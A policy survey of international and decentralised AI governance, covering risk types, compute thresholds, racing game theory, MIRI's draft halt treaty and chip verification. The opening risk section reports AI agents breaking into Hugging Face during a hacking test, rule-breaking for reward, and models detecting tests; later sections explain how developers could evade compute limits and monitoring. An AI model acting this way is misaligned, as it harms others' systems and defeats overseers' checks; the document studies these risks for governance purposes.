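# International, Community and Decentralised Governance of Advanced AI

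## The risks, and what a governance arrangement can change

Advanced AI means general-purpose AI at or beyond the level of today's strongest systems, including possible systems that exceed humans in most fields. Its extreme form would be superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable models and still mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Governments, researchers and campaigners have proposed other arrangements. Some want states to agree on limits and check each other's compliance, while others want to give the public a say in how a model behaves. Still others would distribute models, computing power or defensive technology widely so that nobody controls them all.

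Supporters of these arrangements often misunderstand one another because they are worried about different risks: losing control of AI, its deliberate misuse, a race to build it, or its concentration in a few hands.

### The dangers

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot stop them in time. In July 2026 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates frontier models, published a *Brief independent investigation* (2026) of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

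Concern about more capable systems starts with how developers train them. Training rewards behaviour that looks right, and a capable system can find unintended ways to earn the reward. Many different goals also produce the same good behaviour during training, so developers cannot tell which goal they have instilled. Whatever the goal, a system is more likely to reach it if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihood of this ending in catastrophe remains disputed. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, found that developers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also found that leading models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, which makes a good test result less reassuring.

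Misuse occurs when an AI system does what its user wants and the user wants something harmful. According to the panel, criminals have already used AI to help with cyberattacks. The fear is that novices will gain abilities in biotechnology and hacking that used to take years of training. Making AI more obedient would not prevent this, and might make a model more useful to someone who wants to do harm.

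Racing does most of its harm indirectly, by giving companies or states a reason to take risks that they would otherwise refuse. President Trump summed up the attitude behind racing in September 2026 when he declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues describe three ways a state can lose such a race: its rival overtakes it, one side starts a war to avoid falling behind, or the winner builds something it cannot control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it.

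There is some doubt about how much the United States and China are racing each other. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could provoke one. The pressure to race is easier to see between companies.

Concentration of power is the danger that a few companies, states or people come to control AI so capable that nobody else can check them. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence let one country dominate all others, the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country too, and a coup would become far easier. Computing power and model development are already concentrated. In 2025, according to figures collected by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States held 75% of the computing power in the world's 500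 largest known AI clusters and China 15%, and private firms produced 91% of notable models. *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), written by someone who works on AI safety, warns that concentration could be the "default path", since more capable systems have so far required ever larger and more expensive data centres. It also warns against putting a trusted government or a careful company in charge to deal with AI's other dangers, since real threats have been used before to justify taking away people's freedom.

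### What rules can take hold of

Governments can regulate a model's capability only indirectly, through rules on chips, the computing power they supply, research, model weights, and deployment.

Computing power, or compute, attracts the most attention because it is physical. Very few firms can make the necessary equipment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI identifies three steps in the supply chain where one company has 80% or more of the world market: ASML in the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in the manufacture of leading-edge chips, and Nvidia in the design of AI chips. The finished chips go into buildings that are hard to hide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs at well over 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use.

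Compute is also countable. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A common estimate of the total for a training run is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model, whose learned values are its weights) and D the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the model trains. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of learning. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about 4 more.

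Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the chip often used as a unit of AI computing capacity, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in real training, so the run would occupy about 1,900 of them for three months. A regulator who knows how many chips a company has, and how long it runs them, can therefore calculate the largest training run the company could have completed. Draft treaties and several existing regulatory frameworks set their thresholds in FLOP for this reason.

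But the number is only a proxy for danger. For a model that uses only part of its parameters on any one token, N should count only that part. The formula also leaves out the computing used to run a finished model, and developers now get better answers by using more of it. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer FLOP, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. Kryś and colleagues point out that a developer can also try to evade a threshold by splitting one run among several cloud providers, and that methods requiring less communication between computers have made this easier.

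Model weights are harder to keep control of than chips because they are a file, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor how people use the model and cut off abusers. It gives up nearly all of that control if it releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI rates a developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" once the weights are public, and for private models as the maximum available "but currently insufficient". Private weights can also be stolen, which gives the thief the result of the training run without paying for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that experts generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level means resistance to the most determined state-backed thieves.

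Research is the hardest input to control. A government can fund it, classify it or forbid some of it, but a better training method may fit in a short paper and move between companies in one person's head. That limits what control over hardware can achieve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that while threats to sabotage a rival's data centres hold back the largest projects, algorithms and chips go on improving until a dangerous project no longer needs a large data centre.

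Deployment rules govern who may use a model, for what purposes, with which safeguards and under whose oversight. They are comparatively easy to write and are the natural way to deal with misuse, but they come too late for some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so a law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered them.

### Who decides, and who holds the model

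People call very different arrangements "decentralised", and the word blurs the distinction between who makes the rules and who holds the capability, meaning who can run and change a model without asking permission. The two can differ widely within a single arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who makes the rules | Who holds the capability |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty that limits training | Governments, jointly | A few developers; above the limit, nobody |
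| An open-weight release | The developer, up to the moment of release | Anyone with the file and hardware to run it |
| A public vote on a model's rules | The public, as far as the company accepts the result | The company |
| A decentralised training network | The participants, through the software they agree to run | Potentially everyone who contributes |

An open-weight release spreads capability about as widely as possible, but one company usually makes the decision for everyone it will affect. A public vote gives many people a say, but the company keeps the weights, so voters depend on its good faith unless a law requires it to follow the result. A treaty gives states control over rule-making and may leave capability as concentrated as before.

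Only the decentralised network aims to spread both, and Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no such network had yet done entirely without central coordination. They also distinguish decentralised training from distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates work at several distant sites. Using several sites does not by itself spread power. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre and still held the resulting model alone.

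Possessing a model is also a matter of degree. A person who downloads the weights of a very large model may not own a machine that can run it, and running thousands of copies takes a computing cluster that few can afford. So a government keeps some control through hardware even after the weights are released. Kryś and colleagues make this point against treating open weights as the complete diffusion of a capability.

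### When an agreement needs enforcing

The usual objection to any agreement on restraint is that the other side will cheat. Whether this rules out an agreement depends on what each side would gain by cheating, as two simple games illustrate. In both, two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's, and higher is better.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these values to illustrate a race that both sides recognise as very risky:

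| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing gains A one point in either case, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Trust does not help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back. An agreement has to penalise racing by more than the point it gains. If inspectors catch every breach, a penalty slightly above 1 is enough, but if they catch only half, the penalty has to exceed 2.

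Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence creates another game, which they call a trust dilemma and others call a stag hunt. Their numbers, arranged so that A's payoff comes first, are these:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A prefers to hold back if B does, and races only out of fear that B will. A needs surprisingly little assurance to hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so A does better to hold back whenever p is above one in nine. This is the basis for Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification, the means by which the parties check on each other, could be far from perfect and still work. However, the threshold depends heavily on the lone racer's payoff. If that payoff rises from 2 to 9, the game is still a stag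 hunt, but A needs to be more than 50% sure that B will hold back.

None of these payoffs has been measured, and the disagreement over which game fits is about how dangerous a race would be and how much the winner would gain. Katzke and Futerman reason that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, it is also powerful enough to provoke a war, to destroy its maker if control fails, or to end democracy at home. This is a good argument against people who believe superintelligence would be that powerful, but it is less persuasive to a government that expects AI to bring a large but ordinary advantage.

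Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take up the second quantity. They doubt that the winner would gain a decisive lead, because a rival can steal weights, copy methods or sabotage a data centre, so they cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly true, but racing still gains A a point if B races and makes no difference to A's payoff if B holds back, so a nervous government would still race. They rely on deterrence and the additional benefits of cooperation to give it a reason to hold back.

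Formal models suggest that whether competing developers want an agreement depends largely on how dangerous they think recklessness is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a repeated game in which two players who are always careful expect 59 points each. Two who are always reckless expect 68 × (1 − p) each, where p is the risk of ruin that recklessness builds up. If that risk is below about 13%, both are better off reckless, and neither has any reason to want an agreement.

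In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result for two profit-seeking firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower pace. Once the leading firm's AI outpaces safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. At levels in between, either outcome can sustain itself, and assurance might lead the firms to restraint. Secrecy makes cheating more tempting, because a firm that can hide a new capability for a while can build up a longer lead before its rival responds.

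For states, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask how bad the catastrophe must be before a moratorium serves each side's own interest. Bad enough, they find, and both will stop of their own accord. But two states that are nearly level with each other are the most tempted to sprint, and the authors concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. (The study is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.)

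If these models are even roughly right, inspectors can reassure a government that already fears the race, but they will not persuade one that expects to win it safely. Persuading that government requires shared evidence of the danger, which may have to come before inspections.

### Comparing the proposals

Five questions bring out where one arrangement is stronger than another.

1. Which danger does it reduce? A cap on training might slow a race and do nothing about criminals who use models that already exist.
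2. Whom must it bind? The United States and China between them host about 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters, so an agreement on big data centres could start with two governments. A rule about weights that are already public would have to reach everyone with a copy.
3. How would anyone detect a breach? Satellites can spot a large data centre, but not a new training method or an unreleased model.
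4. Who decides? This includes who may change the rules later, and whether the people who bear the risk have any say.
5. Which danger might it make worse? An authority strong enough to stop every dangerous project would itself be a concentration of power, while a release of weights meant to loosen the grip of a few companies also equips whoever wants to misuse them.

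## A treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

The most direct way to end the race to superintelligence is for everyone in it to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for doing this, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Its four authors are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train much more capable ones until researchers knew how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues think this might take decades.

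They mainly fear loss of control, but their case does not depend on governments being certain of disaster. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They argue that no government would accept such odds from any other technology.

### Who joins and who decides

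The United States and China would found the coalition and bring in other states later. Under Article I, every member promises not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone on its territory from building it. Members must also help each other stop anyone outside the coalition from building it, or at least not obstruct those efforts. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI has this ability, so the article also presumes that anyone who exceeds the treaty's training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

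Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its only initial members. They must agree on every active decision, and either can veto actions by the coalition's technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both council members approve it.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spread power more widely. It proposed a council with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. The council would decide most questions by majority, and every member state would also have a vote in an annual conference. Scher and colleagues now argue that power over the treaty should reflect power over AI, and that the coalition can respond faster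 if fewer governments have to approve a change.

That is true only when the two founders agree. The unanimity rule makes the limits hard to weaken, which the paper presents as a strength, but equally hard to tighten. It also seems to let either founder escape inspection. A member can request a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, but the council has to approve each visit by consensus, and nothing in the article stops a council member from blocking a visit to its own territory. The earlier version required only a majority. Article X still leaves the two governments free to watch each other with their own intelligence services, so a refusal would at least attract attention.

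### What the limits allow

Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first show its code and data to the technical body. The developer may use only training techniques from an approved list and needs written permission from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

The treaty separately bans post-training, or further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP. This ban is mainly for models that predate the treaty. Many of these models' weights are already public, and governments could not recall them but could forbid people to make large improvements to the models. The technical body may grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, if neither founder objects.

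The limit on new training is low by the standards of the industry. These are estimates and legal thresholds published by 2025:

| Model or rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the proposed ban |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, its successor trained to reason | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
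| GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023 | more than 10²⁵ | more than 10 |
| Extra duties under the EU's AI Act | 10²⁵ | 10 |
| Reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | 10²⁶ | 100 |

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. About 30 were above 10²⁵, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026. The treaty would therefore forbid developers to repeat much of what they have already done. Scher and colleagues argue that the limit needs a margin because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better methods will get more out of the same amount of computing. They also point out that earlier arms treaties set limits below existing stocks. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made its signatories scrap dozens of large warships.

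A developer might try to break these limits in secret, so Article V regulates the chips. Any linked group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Each country has 120 days to find and register its clusters. Owners keep their chips, although a university or small company might have to move its cluster into a larger data centre and use it remotely.

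The number 16 makes sense only alongside the training limits. In real training an H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 40% of its capacity, so 16 of them deliver

16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

Dividing each limit by this rate gives the time the largest unregistered cluster would need to reach that limit. The last column gives the time for a very large data centre.

| Limit | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
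|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | 18 days | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP (ban on post-training) | 6 months | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban on all training) | 5 years | 7 hours |

Someone with 16 unregistered chips could reach the monitored range in less than three weeks but would need five years to break the main ban. Scher and colleagues estimate about one week and two years under assumptions more favourable to a cheater, in which the chips run at 50% of capacity and use a less precise number format that roughly doubles their speed. Two years is still a long time to hide an illegal training run that uses a third as much computation as DeepSeek-V3's.

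The limit on post-training fits less well. Sixteen chips would exceed it in six months, or in about ten weeks on the paper's assumptions. Article II also counts a cluster's memory, which makes it hard to retrain the largest public models on so little hardware, but smaller models could still be retrained. For those, the ban depends on people obeying the law or reporting others who break it.

Registering large data centres would not be enough, because the biggest could break the main ban within a working day. Article VII therefore requires continuous checks on how registered chips are being used. If inspectors cannot determine how chips are being used, the owner must switch them off. Article VI extends tracking back to the factories, so that new chips go straight into registered facilities.

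### Research, outsiders and the end of the halt

Because better methods can make up for missing compute, Article VIII restricts research on training general-purpose AI and on designing and manufacturing more efficient AI chips. It also restricts research on training across many small, scattered sites, which would let people get around the cluster limit. Researchers could still work on particular applications such as drug discovery. Members may not fund, teach or publish research in the prohibited category, and under Article IX each must set up an agency to penalise people who carry it out.

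Members would not supply AI chips or chip-making machines to non-members without special permission, although non-members could still rent computing power in monitored data centres. If a government or company appeared to be building superintelligence, Article XII would allow a member to respond with sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes. These would be a last resort, after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless time was too short. The attacking state would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

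The treaty is designed to be hard to leave. Article XV requires a year's notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it can still face the actions that Article XII allows. It is very doubtful that the United States or China would give up every large AI data centre in order to leave. The paper notes that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. It suggests that worried members could fit each other's clusters with remote kill switches, but the draft treaty does not include this.

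The treaty has no expiry date, and its articles don't list conditions for ending the halt. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest several: a research field with years of success at making AI do what its developers intend, broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments might also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power. In practice, the halt would end when the council agreed to raise the limits, so either founder could prolong it indefinitely. That protects against recklessness, but a country that benefits from the halt could also prolong it for reasons other than safety.

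### A milder, conditional treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals of the preceding two years and recommends a less drastic treaty. It would also need the United States and China and begin with a compute threshold, but developers that crossed the threshold would face scrutiny instead of a ban. Public AI safety institutes, like the one in Britain, would set the threshold and test models above it during development, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private auditors would examine each developer's security and handling of risk. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to pause the model's development. Ideally, the same rules would apply to military models.

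The proposed treaty leaves the choice of compute threshold to the institutes. The proposals reviewed in the paper range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. This factor of ten thousand suggests how little is known about the level at which danger begins.

If most models turn out to be safe, a conditional treaty sacrifices much less than a halt, because developers could continue their research and the public would get better models. But it works only if the institutes can recognise a dangerous model in time. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make tests for this reliable and comprehensive, and they quote the British institute's warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The UN panel also found that models are getting better at noticing tests, which adds to the problem.

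A lot therefore depends on how the institutes treat unclear results, and the proposal is ambiguous about this. It says the institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, yet the duty to pause arises when they determine that the risk is unacceptable. Officials who took the first rule literally might approve very few frontier models, which would bring the treaty close to a halt on frontier development. If they followed only the second, a developer could proceed unless someone had proved its model dangerous. Researchers also disagree about this. Scholefield and colleagues report that Luca Righetti wants tests clear enough to persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide evidence that it is safe.

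Scher and colleagues answer that waiting for warning signs is dangerous. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a successor. Waiting also lets more chips spread around the world and gives governments more time to build secret facilities. This is a good reason to stop early if one accepts Scher and colleagues' view of the danger. A government that considers a catastrophe very unlikely would probably prefer the conditional treaty, which imposes the burdens of a pause only when the evidence justifies one.

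### Getting there in stages

MIRI does not expect the United States and China to sign all fifteen articles immediately. Its paper describes a gradual route, which it presents as one possibility and not as a recommendation.

The two governments would begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would also start tracking chips at home and studying ways to check compliance. Next they would open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and warn each other of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and jointly test inspections only after these steps, and the full treaty would follow. In the last two stages, after the halt has begun, the world would solve the problems that made it necessary and then build superintelligence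 safely.

MIRI's research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* separates the capacity to halt AI development from the decision to do so. It calls the capacity an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI across borders. A coordinated halt would come later. This approach could appeal to governments that want the ability to stop but are not yet worried enough to use it. A conditional treaty could serve as an intermediate stage, because it would need many of the same measures, including records of chip sales and inspections of data centres.

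Each stage of the gradual route takes time, and the paper's own argument for acting soon is that delay makes a halt harder to enforce. The paper accepts slow steps on the grounds that fast ones have no political support.

### Would governments sign it?

As of mid-2025, Scher and colleagues wrote, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated in the conference version of the paper, published that July, that the political will did not exist. MIRI replies that many policies lack political will until it suddenly appears, and that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could change matters quickly.

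Polls cited by Roussel and colleagues provide some evidence of public support, with 64% of Americans agreeing that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But that statement is easy to agree with, and the pollsters did not ask whether respondents would accept decades without more capable models, restrictions on research or air strikes on foreign data centres.

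Critics also say that restraint would help China. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that shortly after a public call to prohibit superintelligence, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced investments of more than $53 billion toward building it. This is a serious argument against the United States pausing alone, but the MIRI draft would bind both countries, and it acknowledges that the United States would gain little from a unilateral pause.

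A better criticism is that the case for the treaty is less developed than the case for worrying. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supports its warning much more fully than its claims that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now. Scher and colleagues fill part of this gap by explaining why they reject shorter pauses and looser rules, but they do not estimate how likely their treaty is to hold or compare that with the chances of the alternatives.

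The hope for a crisis is also uncomfortable because the event most likely to persuade governments would be a serious accident, and a system capable of causing one may be what the treaty should have prevented. Scholefield and colleagues expect people to react mainly to harm they can see, so they want companies to report smaller incidents to build up evidence earlier.

### Limits that go out of date

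Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the ban would no longer cover it. The cluster limit would fail sooner, and to keep the same protection inspectors would have to lower it from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and to less than one after three. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues say that monitoring those would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

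Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

The treaty aims to slow research, and to adjust its compute limits if that fails. Article XIII lets the technical body test models from the monitored range to see whether developers are getting more from the same amount of compute. The body could then propose lower limits. But a lasting change needs the agreement of both founding governments, so either could keep an outdated limit in place.

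Existing models could also provide a way around the treaty. The draft restricts training much more tightly than use because its authors judged that the models of August 2025 could not do enough AI research to bring superintelligence much closer. A treaty signed today, more than a year later, would leave stronger models in use. If those models could discover better training methods, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask models to do, which the authors consider harder than detecting a training run and perhaps impossible. They believe their plan would have been sufficient when they wrote it, but warn that it may not remain so.

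### The price of restricting research

The paper calls restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but makes an exception because its authors see no other way to stop progress, and they hope to keep the damage small. The paper estimates that between a few thousand and tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments could pay some of them to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists after the Cold War.

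Other precedents show that governments and scientists can restrict knowledge, at least for a while. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, though the courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Scher and colleagues caution that such cases show a measure is possible, not that it would work for AI.

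The boundary will be harder to draw than in those cases. A researcher who finds a more efficient way to train a model for drug discovery may have found a better way to train models in general. The ban on better AI chips also affects an industry that uses some of the same manufacturing processes for smartphones. Officials would have to decide which results people may publish, and they would have good reason to be cautious, because a wrong approval could do enormous harm while few people would notice a useful discovery that never happened. So the restriction would probably grow wider than intended. That may be worth accepting to avoid extinction, but it should be counted among the treaty's drawbacks.

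### States that stay outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcement elsewhere, the halt might last a couple of years before someone else reached the same point. For a longer halt, other countries would therefore have to join or be kept from advancing.

The draft offers them access to chips and the coalition's protection. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share of AI's benefits the most promising incentives, and cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and have means of enforcement. Taiwan, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does under nuclear rules.

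These offers may not satisfy a country that thinks it can win. The model by Roussel and colleagues has an outcome called Subversion, in which the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe, while a weaker rival keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake and worries less about the danger. A halt can therefore be unstable even when the leader sincerely wants one.

The remaining option against a country outside the treaty is force. Abecassis describes the coalition as a defensive military alliance, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. Sabotage or a strike might stop a small country's project. But members' promise not to retaliate does not bind an outsider, and a strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of war the treaty is meant to make less likely. The bargain is much safer if every nuclear power joins at the start.

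### The power of two governments

The draft treaty would monitor most AI chips, track researchers and require American and Chinese approval for every sizeable training run in any member country. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but consider the alternative worse. They argue that without a halt, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. To limit the risk of abuse, they propose narrow powers, transparency and shared control.

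The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near and someone could control it. It is less persuasive if neither is true, because the new powers would exist from the first day. The current draft also shares very little control. Other members may suggest amendments, but only the council can adopt them. The council decides whether a strike under Article XII was justified, so a founder that attacked a third country could apparently veto a finding against itself.

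Brazil or India might ask why it should accept inspections, under rules it cannot change, from the two countries that did most to create the danger. The founders can invite others onto the council, and the earlier fifteen-member version is a possible model for a broader one. But every additional veto would make it harder to tighten the limits as methods improve. Returning to majority voting would avoid that, but the United States or China could be outvoted on what it regards as a matter of survival, and might refuse to join.

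## Checking compliance, and chips that cannot train new models

Any government that restrains its AI developers under a treaty will want to know whether the other parties are doing the same. For a halt like the one MIRI has drafted, inspectors would have to find out where the AI chips are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone is still doing banned research.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites in 1987. AI chips are harder to check than missiles in one way, because the same chip can do permitted work one day and forbidden work the next. Finding a chip therefore doesn't show whether its owner is complying.

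### Finding the chips

Most verification proposals start with hardware, because frontier AI needs so much of it. According to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, the computing power used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

The basic tool is a register of chips. Governments would record chips as they leave the factory, or count those already in data centres, and then make sure that they stay where they should be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, MIRI, 2024) considers this more reliable than hunting for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Owners also leave tax records. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine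 Nautilus that a business that buys $10 million of computers will certainly tell the tax authorities, since it would otherwise lose a large tax saving. A register would not show how companies and governments use their computing power, but it would reveal how much they have, which some of them would rather keep secret.

Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, to count the chips and set up cameras that would show if any were removed. This needs no new technology, but it means letting foreign officials into some of a country's most closely guarded buildings.

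A less intrusive method is for chips to report their own location. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the delay would show the maximum distance between the chip and each server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must have come from less than about 150 kilometres away. The chip could reveal only its general region, and no inspector would have to enter the building. But owners would need new chips or an additional processor beside each old one. Scher and Thiergart also think chips would probably have to become more secure before a rival government could trust their reports.

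Satellites and electricity meters reveal even less about a company's work. Infrared images can show the heat from an undeclared data centre, and large training runs typically draw a lot of power for a sustained period. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty hardware-based methods from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and puts power monitoring in the first category for coarse detection. But power monitoring on its own cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published figures on how often it would raise a false alarm.

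### Seeing what the chips are doing

Some data that cloud companies already collect can help identify AI training. Ansari reports that software using measurements such as power consumption and network traffic has recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the operators in those settings had no reason to hide anything, and researchers have not systematically tested the software against deliberate disguise, so the 95% figure is of little use to a treaty negotiator.

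Inspectors would get stronger evidence by accounting for how a data centre spends its time. The operator logs all its work, and the inspectors re-run a sample to check that the log is accurate. They then work out whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and inspectors audit it every 90 days. The chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours in that time, and each chip-hour can supply about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the inspectors can account for 99% of the hours, the rest could supply only about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the MIRI draft's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. If they can account for only 95%, the rest could supply about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the operator could have broken the ban. At larger data centres, inspectors would need to account for an even higher share of the hours.

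Anyone re-running a company's work needs its code and data. The two governments would want a data centre that both trusted not to leak this material, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Engineers might avoid this by building the check into the hardware. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters are a debugging aid and would not withstand tampering. A stronger design puts a second processor next to the AI chip, inside a protective enclosure, to monitor the chip's work and confirm that it follows the rules without disclosing anything else. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In April 2026 Ansari still classed such meters as needing research and development, and cited an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another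 four years to reach enough chips.

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. Ansari also argues for a more attainable standard, under which tampering with the hardware would leave evidence that inspectors could find later. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard, and meeting it is much easier than making a chip that even a government cannot tamper with.

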